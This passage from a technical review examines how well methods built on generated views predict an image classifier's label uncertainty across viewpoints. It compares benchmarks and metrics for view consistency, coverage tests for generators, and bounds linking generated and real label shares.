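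The errors need a baseline, as the example shows. If the estimate is always zero, it differs from each measured value by that value, so the mean error equals the mean measured uncertainty. The table adds this baseline to the published results. Each cell gives the error, then the correlation.

| Method | Entropy, Objectron | Entropy, ImageNetVid-Robust | Non-mode share, Objectron | Non-mode share, ImageNetVid-Robust |
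|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.077 / – | 0.213 / – | 0.032 / – | 0.093 / – |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.100 / 0.56 | 0.299 / 0.60 | 0.042 / 0.57 | 0.130 / 0.55 |
| Depth completion | 0.062 / 0.59 | – | 0.028 / 0.56 | – |
| Dropout | 0.061 / 0.64 | 0.268 / 0.69 | 0.029 / 0.59 | 0.111 / 0.66 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.073 / 0.66 | 0.281 / 0.61 | 0.031 / 0.64 | 0.118 / 0.57 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 0.069 / 0.55 | 0.144 / 0.73 | 0.031 / 0.49 | 0.067 / 0.68 |

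Augmentation does worse than a constant estimate of zero on both datasets and both measures. Depth completion does better than zero on Objectron, but only by 0.015 nats for entropy and 0.004 for the non-mode share. On ImageNetVid-Robust, dropout and the ensemble also do worse than zero, and only linearised fine-tuning does clearly better.

An uncertainty estimate between zero and twice the measured value is at least as accurate as an estimate of zero. So if a method is less accurate on average than always estimating zero, its estimates must be more than twice the measured value in at least some scenes. On ImageNetVid-Robust, three of the four methods found variation that was absent from the real frames.

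Predicting zero entropy for every scene is a strong baseline because so many scenes are perfectly stable, but it is useless for telling stable scenes from unstable ones. The correlations show that all the methods can do this to some extent. However, the correlation of 0.59 for depth completion means that a linear fit to the estimates explains only about 35% of the variance in measured entropy (0.59²).

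Even that may overstate how well the methods rank unstable scenes. In a hypothetical set of 100 scenes, 90 have a measured and estimated entropy of zero. In the other ten, each value is either 0.4 or 0.8, and the two are unrelated. The overall correlation is 0.89, even though the estimates don't help rank the ten unstable scenes. Tsuei and colleagues saw this pattern on Objectron. Most points in their plots lie at or near zero on both axes, and the correlation among the rest looks weak.

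Some of the error comes from using only 20 views. If 85% of scenes never changed label, and one view in five got a second label in the other 15%, the mean non-mode share would be 0.03, about the same as on Objectron. Two independent samples of 20 views from one of the unstable scenes would differ in non-mode share by about 0.10 on average, so even a perfect generator would have an error of about 0.015 over all scenes. Depth completion's error of 0.028 is much closer to the 0.032 error from always answering zero than to 0.015.

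The differences between methods on Objectron are also small. The correlations for depth completion and for dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, each varied by about 0.05 between the three training runs, so the order of the two methods could easily change. The measured distances gave depth completion no clear advantage over dropout.

The margin between a picture's two highest logits may explain why the correlations are so similar. When the margin is small, the label can easily change if either the camera moves or the weights change. Tsuei and colleagues did not test whether depth-based views add anything beyond the margin by comparing scenes whose anchors have the same margin.

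### Results on the two small sets

The small sets show more variation, so zero is a weaker baseline for them. The table covers only the non-mode share because of the problem with the small sets' entropies.

| Method | MiniObjectron, error / correlation | SyntheticObjectron, error / correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.227 / – | 0.291 / – |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.164 / 0.45 | 0.245 / 0.11 |
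| Dropout | 0.143 / 0.61 | 0.254 / 0.05 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.136 / 0.63 | 0.238 / 0.07 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 0.410 / 0.15 | 0.425 / 0.23 |

Linearised fine-tuning was the best method on ImageNetVid-Robust but the worst on both small sets, where its errors were far above the zero baseline. It must have greatly overestimated the variation in some scenes. Its assumed variances came from training on other pictures, and the method does not adjust them when new pictures are less like the training ones.

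Tsuei and colleagues describe the results on both small sets as very poor. That is too harsh for dropout and the ensemble on MiniObjectron, where their correlations are about as high as on Objectron. But with only 18 scenes, a measured correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. Even if there were no true correlation, 18 scenes would often give values anywhere between -0.47 and 0.47, and all four SyntheticObjectron correlations are well inside that range.

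The non-mode share is seven to nine times as high on the small sets as on Objectron, for at least two possible reasons. The small sets' views cover more positions around the object, as intended. The classifier had also trained on Objectron's videos but not on new photographs or computer graphics, so it may classify these pictures less reliably from any angle. There are no results for depth completion on either set, so its performance over a wide range of views is unknown.

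Tsuei and colleagues conclude that they failed to predict the Wellington posterior, and that the reference, the estimates or both must be wrong. This conclusion applies only to the five methods they compared. They did not score conditional priors, conditional GANs or radiance fields, and they left out the StyleGAN2 views because most no longer showed the right object. None of the newer depth networks, diffusion models or scene generators has been tested in the same way either.

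### What a single output already reveals

Generated views would be unnecessary if the classifier's ordinary output could be used to estimate scene entropy. Tsuei and colleagues tried several ways to predict normalized scene entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum, from the anchor alone. The simplest uses the entropy of the anchor's softmax scores, with or without temperature scaling. They also used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can only rise or only fall, to predict measured entropy from one summary of the scores, such as the highest score. Finally, they trained auxiliary networks to predict the entropy from the anchor's logits, softmax scores or embedding, which is the classifier's internal description of the picture.

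The table gives their errors. The other methods' errors are divided by ln 9 for Objectron and ln 30 for ImageNetVid-Robust to put them on the same scale.

| Method | Objectron | ImageNetVid-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| Softmax scores | 0.032 | 0.115 |
| Softmax scores with temperature scaling | 0.035 | 0.204 |
| Isotonic regression, best version | 0.058 | 0.124 |
| Auxiliary network, logits | 0.040 | 0.108 |
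| Auxiliary network, softmax scores | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Auxiliary network, embedding | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Depth completion | 0.028 | – |
| Dropout | 0.028 | 0.079 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 0.032 | 0.042 |

Temperature scaling made the softmax estimate worse because it adjusts the scores to match how often the classifier is right, rather than how often its labels agree within a scene. On ImageNetVid-Robust, the classifier is right about 72% of the time, but its labels within a scene match the most common one about 91% of the time. Scores that match the classifier's accuracy therefore overstate how much its labels vary.

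The auxiliary networks fitted their training scenes well but did much worse on new ones. On ImageNetVid, with logits as input, their squared error was 0.005 on training scenes and 0.019 on validation scenes. The classifier had learned from a frame of each training video, and it misclassified about 5% of its training pictures, compared with 28% of validation pictures. The auxiliary networks may therefore have learned from scenes on which the classifier was unusually stable.

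The results reported by Tsuei and colleagues do not support their inference that a single output contains no usable information about scene uncertainty. Single outputs predict it poorly, as do most of the alternatives. On ImageNetVid-Robust, the auxiliary network that received softmax scores had a lower error than augmentation, dropout and the ensemble. Correlations for the single-picture methods on this set reached about 0.7, close to the 0.73 of linearised fine-tuning. On Objectron, the plain softmax scores did about as well as linearised fine-tuning and better than augmentation.

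Later evidence also suggests that one picture contains some of this information. *Not all Views are Created Equal* measured how much nine networks' descriptions of an object change between neighbouring camera positions. It classed a view as unstable if the average distance between its description and its neighbours' was in the top 3%. It then trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable views from the description of a single picture, and tested it on new objects. The classifier was right for 71% to 77% of real photographs and 82% to 97% of computer-generated ones, depending on the network. The test must have used a fairly even mix of stable and unstable views, because if only 3% were unstable, always answering "stable" would be right 97% of the time.

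This task is easier than predicting scene entropy, because it involves sorting extreme cases into two groups and concerns descriptions instead of labels. But unstable views were also mislabeled more often. On the real photographs, CLIP's accuracy was 78.6% for stable views, 68.5% for unusual views such as upside-down objects, and 48.4% for accidental viewpoints that hide an object's shape. The networks agreed moderately on which views were accidental but hardly at all on which were unusual, so an estimate made for one classifier may not apply to another.

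### Why video frames are a biased sample

The ImageNetVid-Robust reference covers about 0.3 seconds on either side of the anchor. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) found that a classifier that labels one frame correctly is more likely to label another correctly when the two are closer in time. Twenty neighbouring frames therefore vary less than 20 pictures taken at different moments or from different places.

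Human reviewers narrowed the sample further by rejecting 19% of the frame pairs in this collection. They were told to reject a pair if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. That rule was reasonable for Shankar and colleagues, who wanted to know whether classifiers fail on pictures that people see as nearly identical. But it makes the collection less suitable for testing a Wellington posterior, because it removes many of the views most likely to change the label.

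Augmentation shifted and rotated the pictures, probably by much more than a typical scene changes in a third of a second, so its excess variation might be wrong or might reflect changes that a longer video would have shown. The same doubt applies to the results of linearised fine-tuning, because a method that predicts little variation has an advantage when the reference contains little.

Objectron has the opposite mismatch, because the depth-based views cover only a small part of the range in its real frames. In both collections, the estimate and the reference use different nuisance distributions p(g), so even a perfect generator might not match the reference.

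### Material for a fairer test

Tsuei and colleagues considered building thousands of three-dimensional scenes by hand, but found it too expensive. They suggest fitting a radiance field to each Objectron video and using it to create reference pictures from any position. The reference would then also contain generated pictures, and flaws in them could change the labels.

Several existing collections offer many views of one object without that problem, or with better control over it.

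| Collection | Objects | Views of each | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO3D | about 19,000 in 50 categories | about 80 real frames from a walk around the object | one camera path per object |
| Amazon-Berkeley Objects | 8,200 in 103 categories | 72 renderings, 5 degrees apart | computer-generated |
| MVImgNet subset | 15 categories | real photographs in seven directions, 15 degrees apart | few directions |

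*Not all Views are Created Equal* used the first two, and Lilova and colleagues arranged the third to cover directions from 0 to 90 degrees. With renderings 5 degrees apart, a tester can fix p(g) in advance and give the generator the same range. There are eight other views around the anchor if the camera can turn up to 20 degrees either way, and 71 if it can turn a full circle. In the MVImgNet subset, the 20-degree limit leaves at most two other directions. The photographs that Wong and Kolter used, which show each room under 25 lightings, could serve the same purpose for changes of light.

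Known camera positions would also allow real and generated pictures to be compared position by position, a stricter test than the one in the Wellington study. Suppose a classifier labels a cup "bottle" in four of 20 real pictures, all four taken from the left. In generated views from the same 20 positions, it also labels four "bottle", but all four are from the right. The non-mode share is 0.20 in both cases and the entropies match, so the estimate looks perfect, yet the labels differ in eight of the 20 pairs. Comparing by position would also help separate errors in the generated pictures from a poor choice of camera positions.

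The original team's only direct follow-up, the doctoral dissertation *Uncertainty Calibration for Robotic Navigation and Vision* (Tsuei, 2023), repeats the measurements on all four sets but leaves out the attempts to predict them. It describes estimation from a single image as an open problem. Where the range of conditions is known, as for a robot on a factory floor, it suggests measuring scene uncertainty directly in a calibration procedure instead.

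## Checking generated scenes when no second photograph exists

A robot's operator can photograph a factory floor repeatedly, but most pictures that reach a classifier come from places that nobody will photograph again, so there are no other real views to compare with the generated ones. Other checks can still reveal bad generated views. The views may contradict each other or the original photograph, and the generator may produce the wrong range of possibilities for other scenes, where the truth is known. The classifier may also respond differently to generated pictures than to photographs, even when people can't tell them apart.

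### Do the views show one scene?

If a cup has a handle in one picture but not in another where the handle should be visible, the two pictures cannot show the same cup. In *MEt3R*, Asim, Wewer and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a score for a pair of pictures. The score, also called MEt3R, doesn't need camera positions or a real second view.

1. A reconstruction network, DUSt3R, receives both pictures and estimates a point in space for every pixel, using the first camera's coordinates for both.
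2. A second network, DINO, describes each region of both pictures with a list of numbers, called features. These depend more on what the region shows than on how brightly it is lit. A third network, FeatUp, refines the features to the resolution of the picture.
3. Software attaches the features to the points and projects both sets of points into the first camera's picture.
4. Where the projections overlap, the software computes the cosine similarity of the features, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The average is S(I₁, I₂).
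5. The software swaps the pictures, repeats the steps and computes

MEt3R = 1 − ½[S(I₁, I₂) + S(I₂, I₁)]

The score ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better. For example, similarities of 0.92 and 0.88 give a score of 0.10. Real video should score 0 but scores slightly higher, which Asim and colleagues attribute to small errors in DUSt3R and DINO. Comparing features also works better here than comparing colours, because the generated views may be meant to differ in lighting.

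Asim and colleagues compared each frame of a generated video with the next. A scene that changes slightly with every frame can score well and still end up very different from how it began. Comparing every view with the original photograph would test more directly whether the view preserves what the photograph showed.

MEt3R scores only the region where views overlap, so it cannot be used to check newly revealed surfaces, such as the back of a cup. Twenty copies of the original photograph also get an excellent score, as do views that treat the scene as a flat board, because these views are perfectly consistent with each other. A bad score can rule out a set of views, but a good score does not show that they have the right depth or enough variety.

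### Why picture quality is a different question

Two common measures of generated pictures are PSNR and FID. PSNR compares a generated picture with the true one, pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / mean squared error)

where M is the largest possible pixel value. It needs a real photograph from the new position, which is exactly what is missing. Even when a tester has one, PSNR penalizes a generator for painting a plausible red wall behind the cup if the real wall happens to be white.

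FID needs no matching photograph because it compares the statistics of whole sets of pictures. Shuffling the generated views so that each accompanies the wrong original would therefore not change the FID, even though almost every view would then show the wrong scene. In tests by Asim and colleagues on videos of homes, the generator with the best FID among those that accept camera positions was less consistent than others, while the most consistent one had the worst FID because its pictures were blurry.

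Stern, Sobol and Litany (2025), in *Appreciate the View*, tested such measures on views with deliberate faults. They rendered 40 scanned objects from pairs of positions and worked out which parts of each second view were visible in the first. They then had an image generator make valid alternatives by repainting only parts that the first view did not show, and invalid ones by repainting parts that it did show, which should have stayed the same. The table gives average scores against the true second view.

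| Measure | Better if | Valid views | Invalid views |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | higher | 18.18 | 18.69 |
| SSIM, local patterns of brightness | higher | 0.852 | 0.835 |
| LPIPS | lower | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Similarity of CLIP descriptions | higher | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| D_PRISM | lower | 0.299 | 0.703 |

PSNR and CLIP similarity give better scores to the invalid views, and SSIM and LPIPS barely separate the two groups. D_PRISM, the measure that Stern and colleagues propose, separates them clearly. It passes the original picture, the camera movement and the new view together through Zero123, a diffusion model that draws objects from new positions. A small extra network condenses Zero123's internal values into 2,048 numbers. The researchers trained this network to place valid views near the true view and invalid ones, including views from the wrong angle, far from it. D_PRISM is half the distance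 between the numbers for the generated view and those for the true one. It probably benefited from training on the same benchmark as the test, though on a separate part of it.

D_PRISM requires the true view, so it can test a generator but cannot check a view generated from a new photograph. A companion measure, MMD_PRISM, compares a set of generated views with a set of real views of other objects, so it evaluates the generator as a whole. A simpler experiment in the paper is more useful for checking a single view. A linear classifier that received only Zero123's internal values, without the extra network or the true view, distinguished valid from invalid views with an AUC of 0.90. The AUC was 0.73 with CLIP descriptions of both pictures and the camera angle, and 0.68 with DINOv2 descriptions. These results are for single objects, and a room with many objects may be harder.

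### When the judge invents a scene

MEt3R depends on a reconstruction network that returns points for any two pictures, even if they have nothing in common. Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026) tested how much this matters in *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, using a benchmark called SysCON3D. They assembled consistent sets of 3 to 21 pictures from nine photographed scenes, then made faulty sets by mixing in pictures from other scenes or adding noise. For each of seven set sizes, a measure passed if it gave the faulty sets a worse average score than the consistent ones. The table shows how often three measures passed. The improved variant keeps MEt3R's reconstruction and features but compares the whole distribution of feature differences instead of taking the average.

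| Fault | MEt3R | Improved variant | MMD_PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture from another scene | 14% | 57% | 43% |
| About 30% of pictures from other scenes | 0% | 100% | 43% |
| Every picture from a random scene | 0% | 100% | 29% |
| Patches of noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing but noise | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 23% | 71% | 63% |

MEt3R scored pure noise as more consistent than real photographs. Noise looks alike everywhere, so its features agree wherever the reconstruction places the points. Paul and colleagues ran MEt3R with MASt3R, a successor to DUSt3R, but found that both networks, and two others, tend to produce false geometry. In the random mixtures, about 89% of the pairs came from different scenes and should have had no overlap, but DUSt3R detected no overlap in only 26% of pairs.

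Averaging the pair scores makes a single bad view hard to notice. Twenty views form 190 pairs, and a bad view is in 19 of them, or 10%. If those pairs score 0.40 and the rest score 0.10, the average is 0.13, which could easily be mistaken for the score of a slightly harder scene. In this example, looking at each view's 19 scores separately would reveal the bad view, unless the network produced a good but false match for it.

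Paul and colleagues recommend an older program, COLMAP. It finds distinctive points that appear in several pictures, discards matches that no camera movement could explain, calculates the camera positions and then estimates depth. If the pictures don't fit together, it can leave some out or produce nothing, which makes the failure visible. The researchers calculate a score from COLMAP's output. For each view, they multiply the share of pixels with a confirmed depth by how closely two depth estimates agree there. They average this over the views, then multiply by ω/360, where ω is the range of directions in degrees that the cameras cover. If 60% of pixels have a confirmed depth, the agreement is 0.9 and the cameras cover half a circle, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27.

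Paul and colleagues compared the COLMAP score with human judgement. Eleven people made 959 choices between pairs of generated videos, and the researchers used these choices to rank eight view generators. For videos based on nine photographs from one collection, the COLMAP score's rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.98, compared with 0.48 for the improved variant of MEt3R and 0.24 for MEt3R itself.

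However, the range of directions alone had a correlation of 0.93, while a COLMAP score without it had 0.76. The videos were supposed to circle the whole scene, so this range mostly showed how much of the circle stayed consistent. Twenty views a few degrees apart, like those in the Wellington experiments, would get a very low score even if they were perfect. The version without the range is more suitable for such views, although it agrees less closely with people.

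COLMAP also performs poorly on blank walls, shiny surfaces, repeated patterns and views with little overlap, so its failure does not prove that the views are inconsistent. Discarding the views it leaves out could distort a label count, because views that are hard for COLMAP may also be hard for the classifier.

### Is the spread right?

Generated views can be consistent and still cover the wrong range of possibilities. A closed cupboard in a photograph has only one true depth, so knowing it cannot show whether the generator drew deep and shallow versions in the right proportions. Checking the proportions requires measured depths from many scenes that the generator did not train on.

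The simplest check is a rank test. For each held-out photograph, the tester generates 19 versions of the cupboard, notes their depths, adds the real depth to the list and sorts the 20 numbers. If the generator draws from the right distribution, nothing distinguishes the real depth from the other 19, so over many photographs it should occupy each of the 20 positions 5% of the time.

Suppose the real depths that fit a photograph are spread evenly from 20 to 60 cm, but the generator draws evenly from only 30 to 50 cm. A quarter of the time, the real depth is below 30 cm and takes the lowest of the 20 positions. Another quarter of the time, it is above 50 cm and takes the highest. In the remaining half, it is equally likely to take any position. The lowest and highest positions therefore each occur 25% + 2.5% = 27.5% of the time, and the other 18 each occur 2.5% of the time. With 500 photographs,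 a generator with the correct spread would put the real depth in each position about 25 times, give or take five, so a distortion this large would be obvious. A generator with too much spread would produce the opposite pattern, with the real depth too often in the middle positions.

Coverage is another way to state this result. The range from the lowest to the highest of the 19 generated depths should contain the real depth 90% of the time (18 of 20 cases), but in the example it does so only 45% of the time.

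A rank test can use any number computed from a picture. For a Wellington posterior, a natural choice is the margin by which the logit of the anchor's label exceeds the highest other logit. The tester would take one more real photograph of each held-out scene and rank its margin among those of 19 generated views. This requires only one extra photograph per scene, instead of the 20 in the empirical reference, but that photograph has to come from the same range of conditions as the generated views. One photograph is weak evidence about a single scene, but the ranks from several hundred scenes would show whether the generated margins vary too much or too little.

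A correct generator must give equal frequencies, but an incorrect one can too, because the test checks only the chosen number. Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, show how much the test's result depends on which number is chosen. Their hardest task was to reconstruct electrical activity at 4,699 places in the brain from 60 electrodes on the scalp. Much of this activity has no effect on the electrodes, just as the inside of a closed cupboard has no effect on a photograph.

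Guo and colleagues simulated 450 test cases and compared two generators for the invisible part. The correlation between the average reconstruction and the truth was almost the same for both, 0.698 and 0.693. But the rank tests showed that one generator's samples had too much total activity and the other's too little. Both also spread the activity too widely. Neither the correlation nor a map of where the first generator's samples varied revealed that generator's error. The map looked plausible, with more variation deep in the brain, where electrodes are less sensitive.

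### A generator that ignores the photograph

A generator can pass some coverage tests without using the photograph at all. Suppose it draws cupboards at random from its training collection. If the test photographs come from a similar collection, their real depths are also effectively random draws from it. The real depth is then equally likely to take any of the 20 positions, so the generator passes even if each photograph clearly shows whether the cupboard is deep or shallow. The generator is sampling from the prior, the range of possibilities before anyone looks at the picture. A label count based on these samples would be the same for every photograph, apart from sampling noise, and would give no information about any particular one.

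*Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) examines this loophole in a test called TARP, which works on whole pictures. The tester chooses a reference picture and calculates the share of generated pictures that are closer to it than the true picture is. If 12 of 20 are closer, the share is 0.6. For a correct generator, all shares between 0 and 1 are equally common over many test cases. The prior passes this test too if the choice of reference does not depend on the measurement, which here is the original photograph.

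One remedy is to make the reference depend on the photograph, for example by using a rough reconstruction of its scene. The true scene is usually close to that reconstruction, while most random draws from the training collection are far from it. Nearly all the shares are therefore close to zero, and the prior fails the check.

Errors can still cancel in this test. Remy and colleagues give an example with two equally common measurements. The generator's spread is too wide for one, so its 50% region contains the truth 70% of the time, and too narrow for the other, so the region contains the truth only 30% of the time. The average is 50%. A second reference gives 60% and 40%, which also average 50%. But using the first reference for the first measurement and the second reference for the other gives (70% + 40%)/2 = 55%, which exposes the fault. In practice, a tester could do something similar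 by running separate tests for bright and dark rooms, or for near and distant objects.

Remy and colleagues build this switching into a loss, a quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = average over reference rules of ∫₀¹ (F(α) − α)² dα

Each rule assigns a reference to every measurement. The generator gives probability α to a region around that reference, and F(α) is how often the truth falls in the region. Squaring the gap between F(α) and α for each rule before averaging prevents one rule's errors from offsetting another's. The researchers prove that, under some conditions on the distributions and the choice of rules, the loss is zero only if the generator has the correct distribution for almost every measurement. The proof applies to the exact loss, so a test on a finite sample of scenes can still miss a fault.

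### Diffusion models with the wrong spread

Remy and colleagues applied the loss to diffusion models for three reconstruction problems: fluid flow, wave scattering and MRI scans. Before the correction, all three models were strongly overconfident, scoring between 0.51 and 0.61 on an independent measure called Mira, where a calibrated model scores 0.67 and an overconfident one scores less. More ordinary training did not help. The researchers also cite a 2026 benchmark in which diffusion models understated uncertainty.

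Training with the new loss increased the spread of the samples by 15% to 58% and brought the Mira scores of all three models into the calibrated range. On wave scattering, the Mira score rose to 0.68, compared with 0.53 and 0.57 for two established losses that also reward variety. The coverage error, the average gap between stated and actual coverage, was 0.11 for fluid flow and 0.28 for wave scattering, compared with 0.17 and 0.35 for the best established loss. The maximum error is 0.5, so 0.28 is still large, and the good Mira score alone does not show that the wave-scattering samples are well calibrated.

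The MRI results are less convincing. One of the established losses had a lower coverage error than the new one but was overconfident according to Mira. The correction also depended on the number of denoising steps. The researchers trained with 20 steps. With 100 or 500 steps, the corrected MRI model left the calibrated range and scored below the uncorrected one. A coverage test therefore applies only to the exact settings tested.

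The same experiments show another reason not to choose a generator by PSNR. For one random draw, the expected squared error is

(error of the average draw)² + variance of the draws

so a generator can improve its score by making all its draws alike, for example by always drawing a cupboard of average depth. In line with this, the PSNR of individual draws fell by 0.35 to 1.9 dB after the correction. The PSNR of the average draw did not change on two of the problems and fell by 0.8 dB on MRI.

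Those models learned from pairs of measurements and true answers. Other methods steer a general-purpose diffusion model towards pictures that fit the measurement. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, studied the approximations behind this steering. At each step, the software has a partly noisy picture and must estimate how well the possible clean versions fit the measurement. Averaging over all the clean versions takes too long, so one popular method checks only how well their mean fits.

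Suppose that in the cupboard example, depths of 20 and 60 cm are still equally likely at some step, and a sensor with a standard error of 5 cm reads 60 cm. The 60 cm depth fits perfectly and the 20 cm depth hardly at all, so the average fit is about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The approximation instead uses the mean depth of 40 cm, which is four standard errors from the reading and has a fit of exp(−½ × 4²) = 0.0003. It therefore understates the fit by a factor of about 1,500 and may steer the picture much too strongly.

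To measure such errors, Burns and Fridovich-Keil replaced all possible pictures with a finite list of examples, for which a computer can calculate the correct distribution at every step. The common approximations gave too much spread at some steps and too little at others. Some weighted the possibilities incorrectly or produced ones that the measurement ruled out. This happened even when a simple measurement left only one real possibility, as long as the prior contained several.

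The evidence comes mostly from small artificial problems, and the errors go in both directions, so it does not support a general correction factor. But wrong weights directly distort a label count. If a generator should draw a cat in 80% of views and a cushion in 20%, but draws them equally often, the non-mode share rises from 0.20 to 0.50 even if the classifier labels every view correctly.

### How far label counts can differ

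Even if a generator gets the geometry and spread right, its scenes could still mislead a classifier that reacts to traces of the generation process. These traces can change the label count only up to a mathematical limit.

Let P be the distribution of real pictures of a scene under the chosen range of conditions, and Q the distribution of generated ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of pictures A:

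TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

A deterministic classifier sorts all possible pictures into sets, one for each label. If A_cat is the set that it labels "cat", then P(A_cat) is the share of real views with that label and Q(A_cat) is the share of generated views. Since A_cat is one of the sets in the definition,

|P(A_cat) − Q(A_cat)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The same holds for every other label, for every classifier, and for the non-mode share. If "cat" is the most common label among real views, with share p, its share among generated views is at least p − TV, so the most common generated label also has at least that share. Swapping real and generated views in this argument gives the bound in the other direction. With a distance of 0.05, for example, a non-mode share of 0.20 in generated views would mean a share between 0.15 and 0.25 in real ones, apart from sampling error.

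A detector, meaning a second classifier that tries to tell real pictures from generated ones, can reveal when the distance is large. If a test contains equal numbers of both, and the detector answers "real" for the pictures in set A, its accuracy is

½P(A) + ½[1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½[P(A) − Q(A)] ≤ ½(1 + TV)

If a detector is right 99% of the time, the distance is therefore at least 0.98. If 80% of the generated views are labelled "cat", the bound then allows any share of the real views, from 0% to 100%, to have that label. A detector that does no better than guessing would not make the bound useful either, because a better detector might still tell the generated views from real ones.

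Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, tested four current image generators. They had a vision-language model describe each of 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of bear and four kinds of big cat, and the generators made 32,200 new pictures from the descriptions. Many of these pictures look like photographs to people, but a network that had not trained on ImageNet could tell them from the real photographs almost every time. Generators that start from the photograph itself may leave fewer traces, but unless someone shows that they do, the total variation bound offers no assurance about their label counts.

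### What separability does and does not imply

The label counts can be close even when the bound is empty. Suppose a generator copies real photographs exactly, except that it always gives one corner pixel an odd brightness value, where the camera always gives an even one. A detector that checks this pixel can always tell the copies from the photographs, so the distance is 1, but an ordinary classifier would almost certainly give a photograph and its copy the same label.

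The traces matter only if they affect the classifier's output. The classifier's labels depend on the picture only through the logits, so the distance between the distributions of real and generated logits also limits the difference in label shares. This distance is never larger than the distance between the distributions of real and generated pictures, and it may be much smaller. A detector could therefore be trained to distinguish real from generated pictures using only the logits. If it succeeds, the classifier responds differently to the two kinds of picture. This test needs real photographs of other scenes, but no second photograph of the scene in question.

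Odunlami and colleagues constructed a worst case by training classifiers on generated pictures with the right labels and real pictures with the labels reversed. One such classifier had an error of 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on real ones. Nobody would train a classifier this way by accident, but the experiment proves that good results on generated pictures don't guarantee good results on real ones. The same method could presumably produce a classifier that is stable on every generated view and erratic on real ones.

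They also prove a guarantee that survives perfect separation. Consider a classifier with two labels that answers "cat" when its score f(x) is positive and "dog" when it is negative. If the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between pictures, no picture closer to x than

|f(x)| / L

can have a different label. With a score of 3 and an L of 0.5, the safe distance is 6. A similar limit on how quickly the correct label can change allows Odunlami and colleagues to bound the extra error on real pictures by the share of them that lies outside every safe neighbourhood of a correctly labelled generated picture. This explains why the odd corner pixel is harmless, since it moves the picture by a tiny distance. For large networks, however, L is usually unknown or too large for the guarantee to be useful.

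Ordinary classifiers did much better than the worst case. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks from 14 families only on generated pictures, then tested them on both generated and real ones. Networks that made more errors on generated pictures also tended to make more on real ones. For the best of the four generators, the error on generated pictures explained 92% of the variance in the error on real pictures.

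The researchers still call the error on generated pictures an unreliable proxy and advise testing on real data. A high correlation shows that the generated pictures rank these networks in roughly the right order, but the measured error can still be too high or too low for all of them. The networks were also trained on generated pictures, whereas the classifier in a Wellington test is usually trained on photographs.

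### Predicting the effect of a new scanner

A medical study comes closer to that situation, with classifiers trained on real images. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked whether generated images can predict how a classifier will perform on images from another scanner or another group of patients. Their generator compresses an image into a code, changes one recorded attribute, such as the type of scanner, and decodes the same code with that change. The result, called a counterfactual, should show what the same patient's image would have looked like if only the scanner had been different.

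Researchers trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one scanner, or from patients of one recorded sex. They measured how much performance changed on generated images representing the other scanner or sex, then on real images from that scanner or sex, taken from different patients matched for age and disease. For comparison, they altered the original images with the usual changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur. In a second experiment, the classifiers sorted mammograms by breast density.

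| Change | Correlation with the real effect, generated images | Correlation, best simple alteration | Direction of effect correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest X-ray, recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Chest X-ray, both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammogram, scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

Predictions based on the generated images (last column) correctly showed that performance would improve on one of the two X-ray scanners, which the simple alterations missed. They were less reliable about the size of the change on mammograms. For one of the three new mammography scanners, their average error was 0.031, only slightly better than the 0.033 of the best simple alteration. For another, some simple alterations were more accurate.

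The correlation of 0.93 also makes the method look better at comparing classifiers than it is. It covers 18 classifiers, nine tested on each X-ray scanner. Performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other, so a method that predicts only this difference would get a high correlation. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of classifiers in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. There are 153 pairs, and 81 compare classifiers tested on different scanners. Getting those 81 right and guessing the rest would give a τ of 81/153 = 0.53 on average. The reported value is 0.49. The generated images therefore showed which change of scanner would reduce performance, but there is little evidence that they showed which classifiers it would affect most. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, too high to come from the difference between the two groups alone.

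The generator had trained on images from all the scanners and both sexes in the tests, though not on the test patients or the disease labels. A user may not have such training images, and predicting the effect of a scanner from which nobody has any images would be harder. The results are also averages over roughly a thousand to several thousand images, so errors on individual images can cancel. They do not show whether one patient's generated image would receive the same label as a real second scan of that patient.

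## What generated scenes can support in safety-critical classification

A dangerous error usually starts with a single misclassified picture, so good average results are not enough. Suppose a driverless shuttle bus approaches a junction, and its classifier labels the sign ahead "priority road", which means that crossing traffic has to give way. If it is really a stop sign, the shuttle may drive into that traffic. Software generates 20 other views of the sign, and the classifier labels those too. The shuttle can then act on the original label, stop and ask a remote operator (deferring), or slow down and take another picture. Generating the views is worthwhile only if disagreement among the labels helps the shuttle choose better than it could without them.

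### Setting the threshold

Let p be the probability that the label is wrong, C_w the cost of acting on a wrong label and C_d the cost of deferring. Acting costs p·C_w on average. If the operator always reads the sign correctly, the shuttle should act only when

p < C_d / C_w

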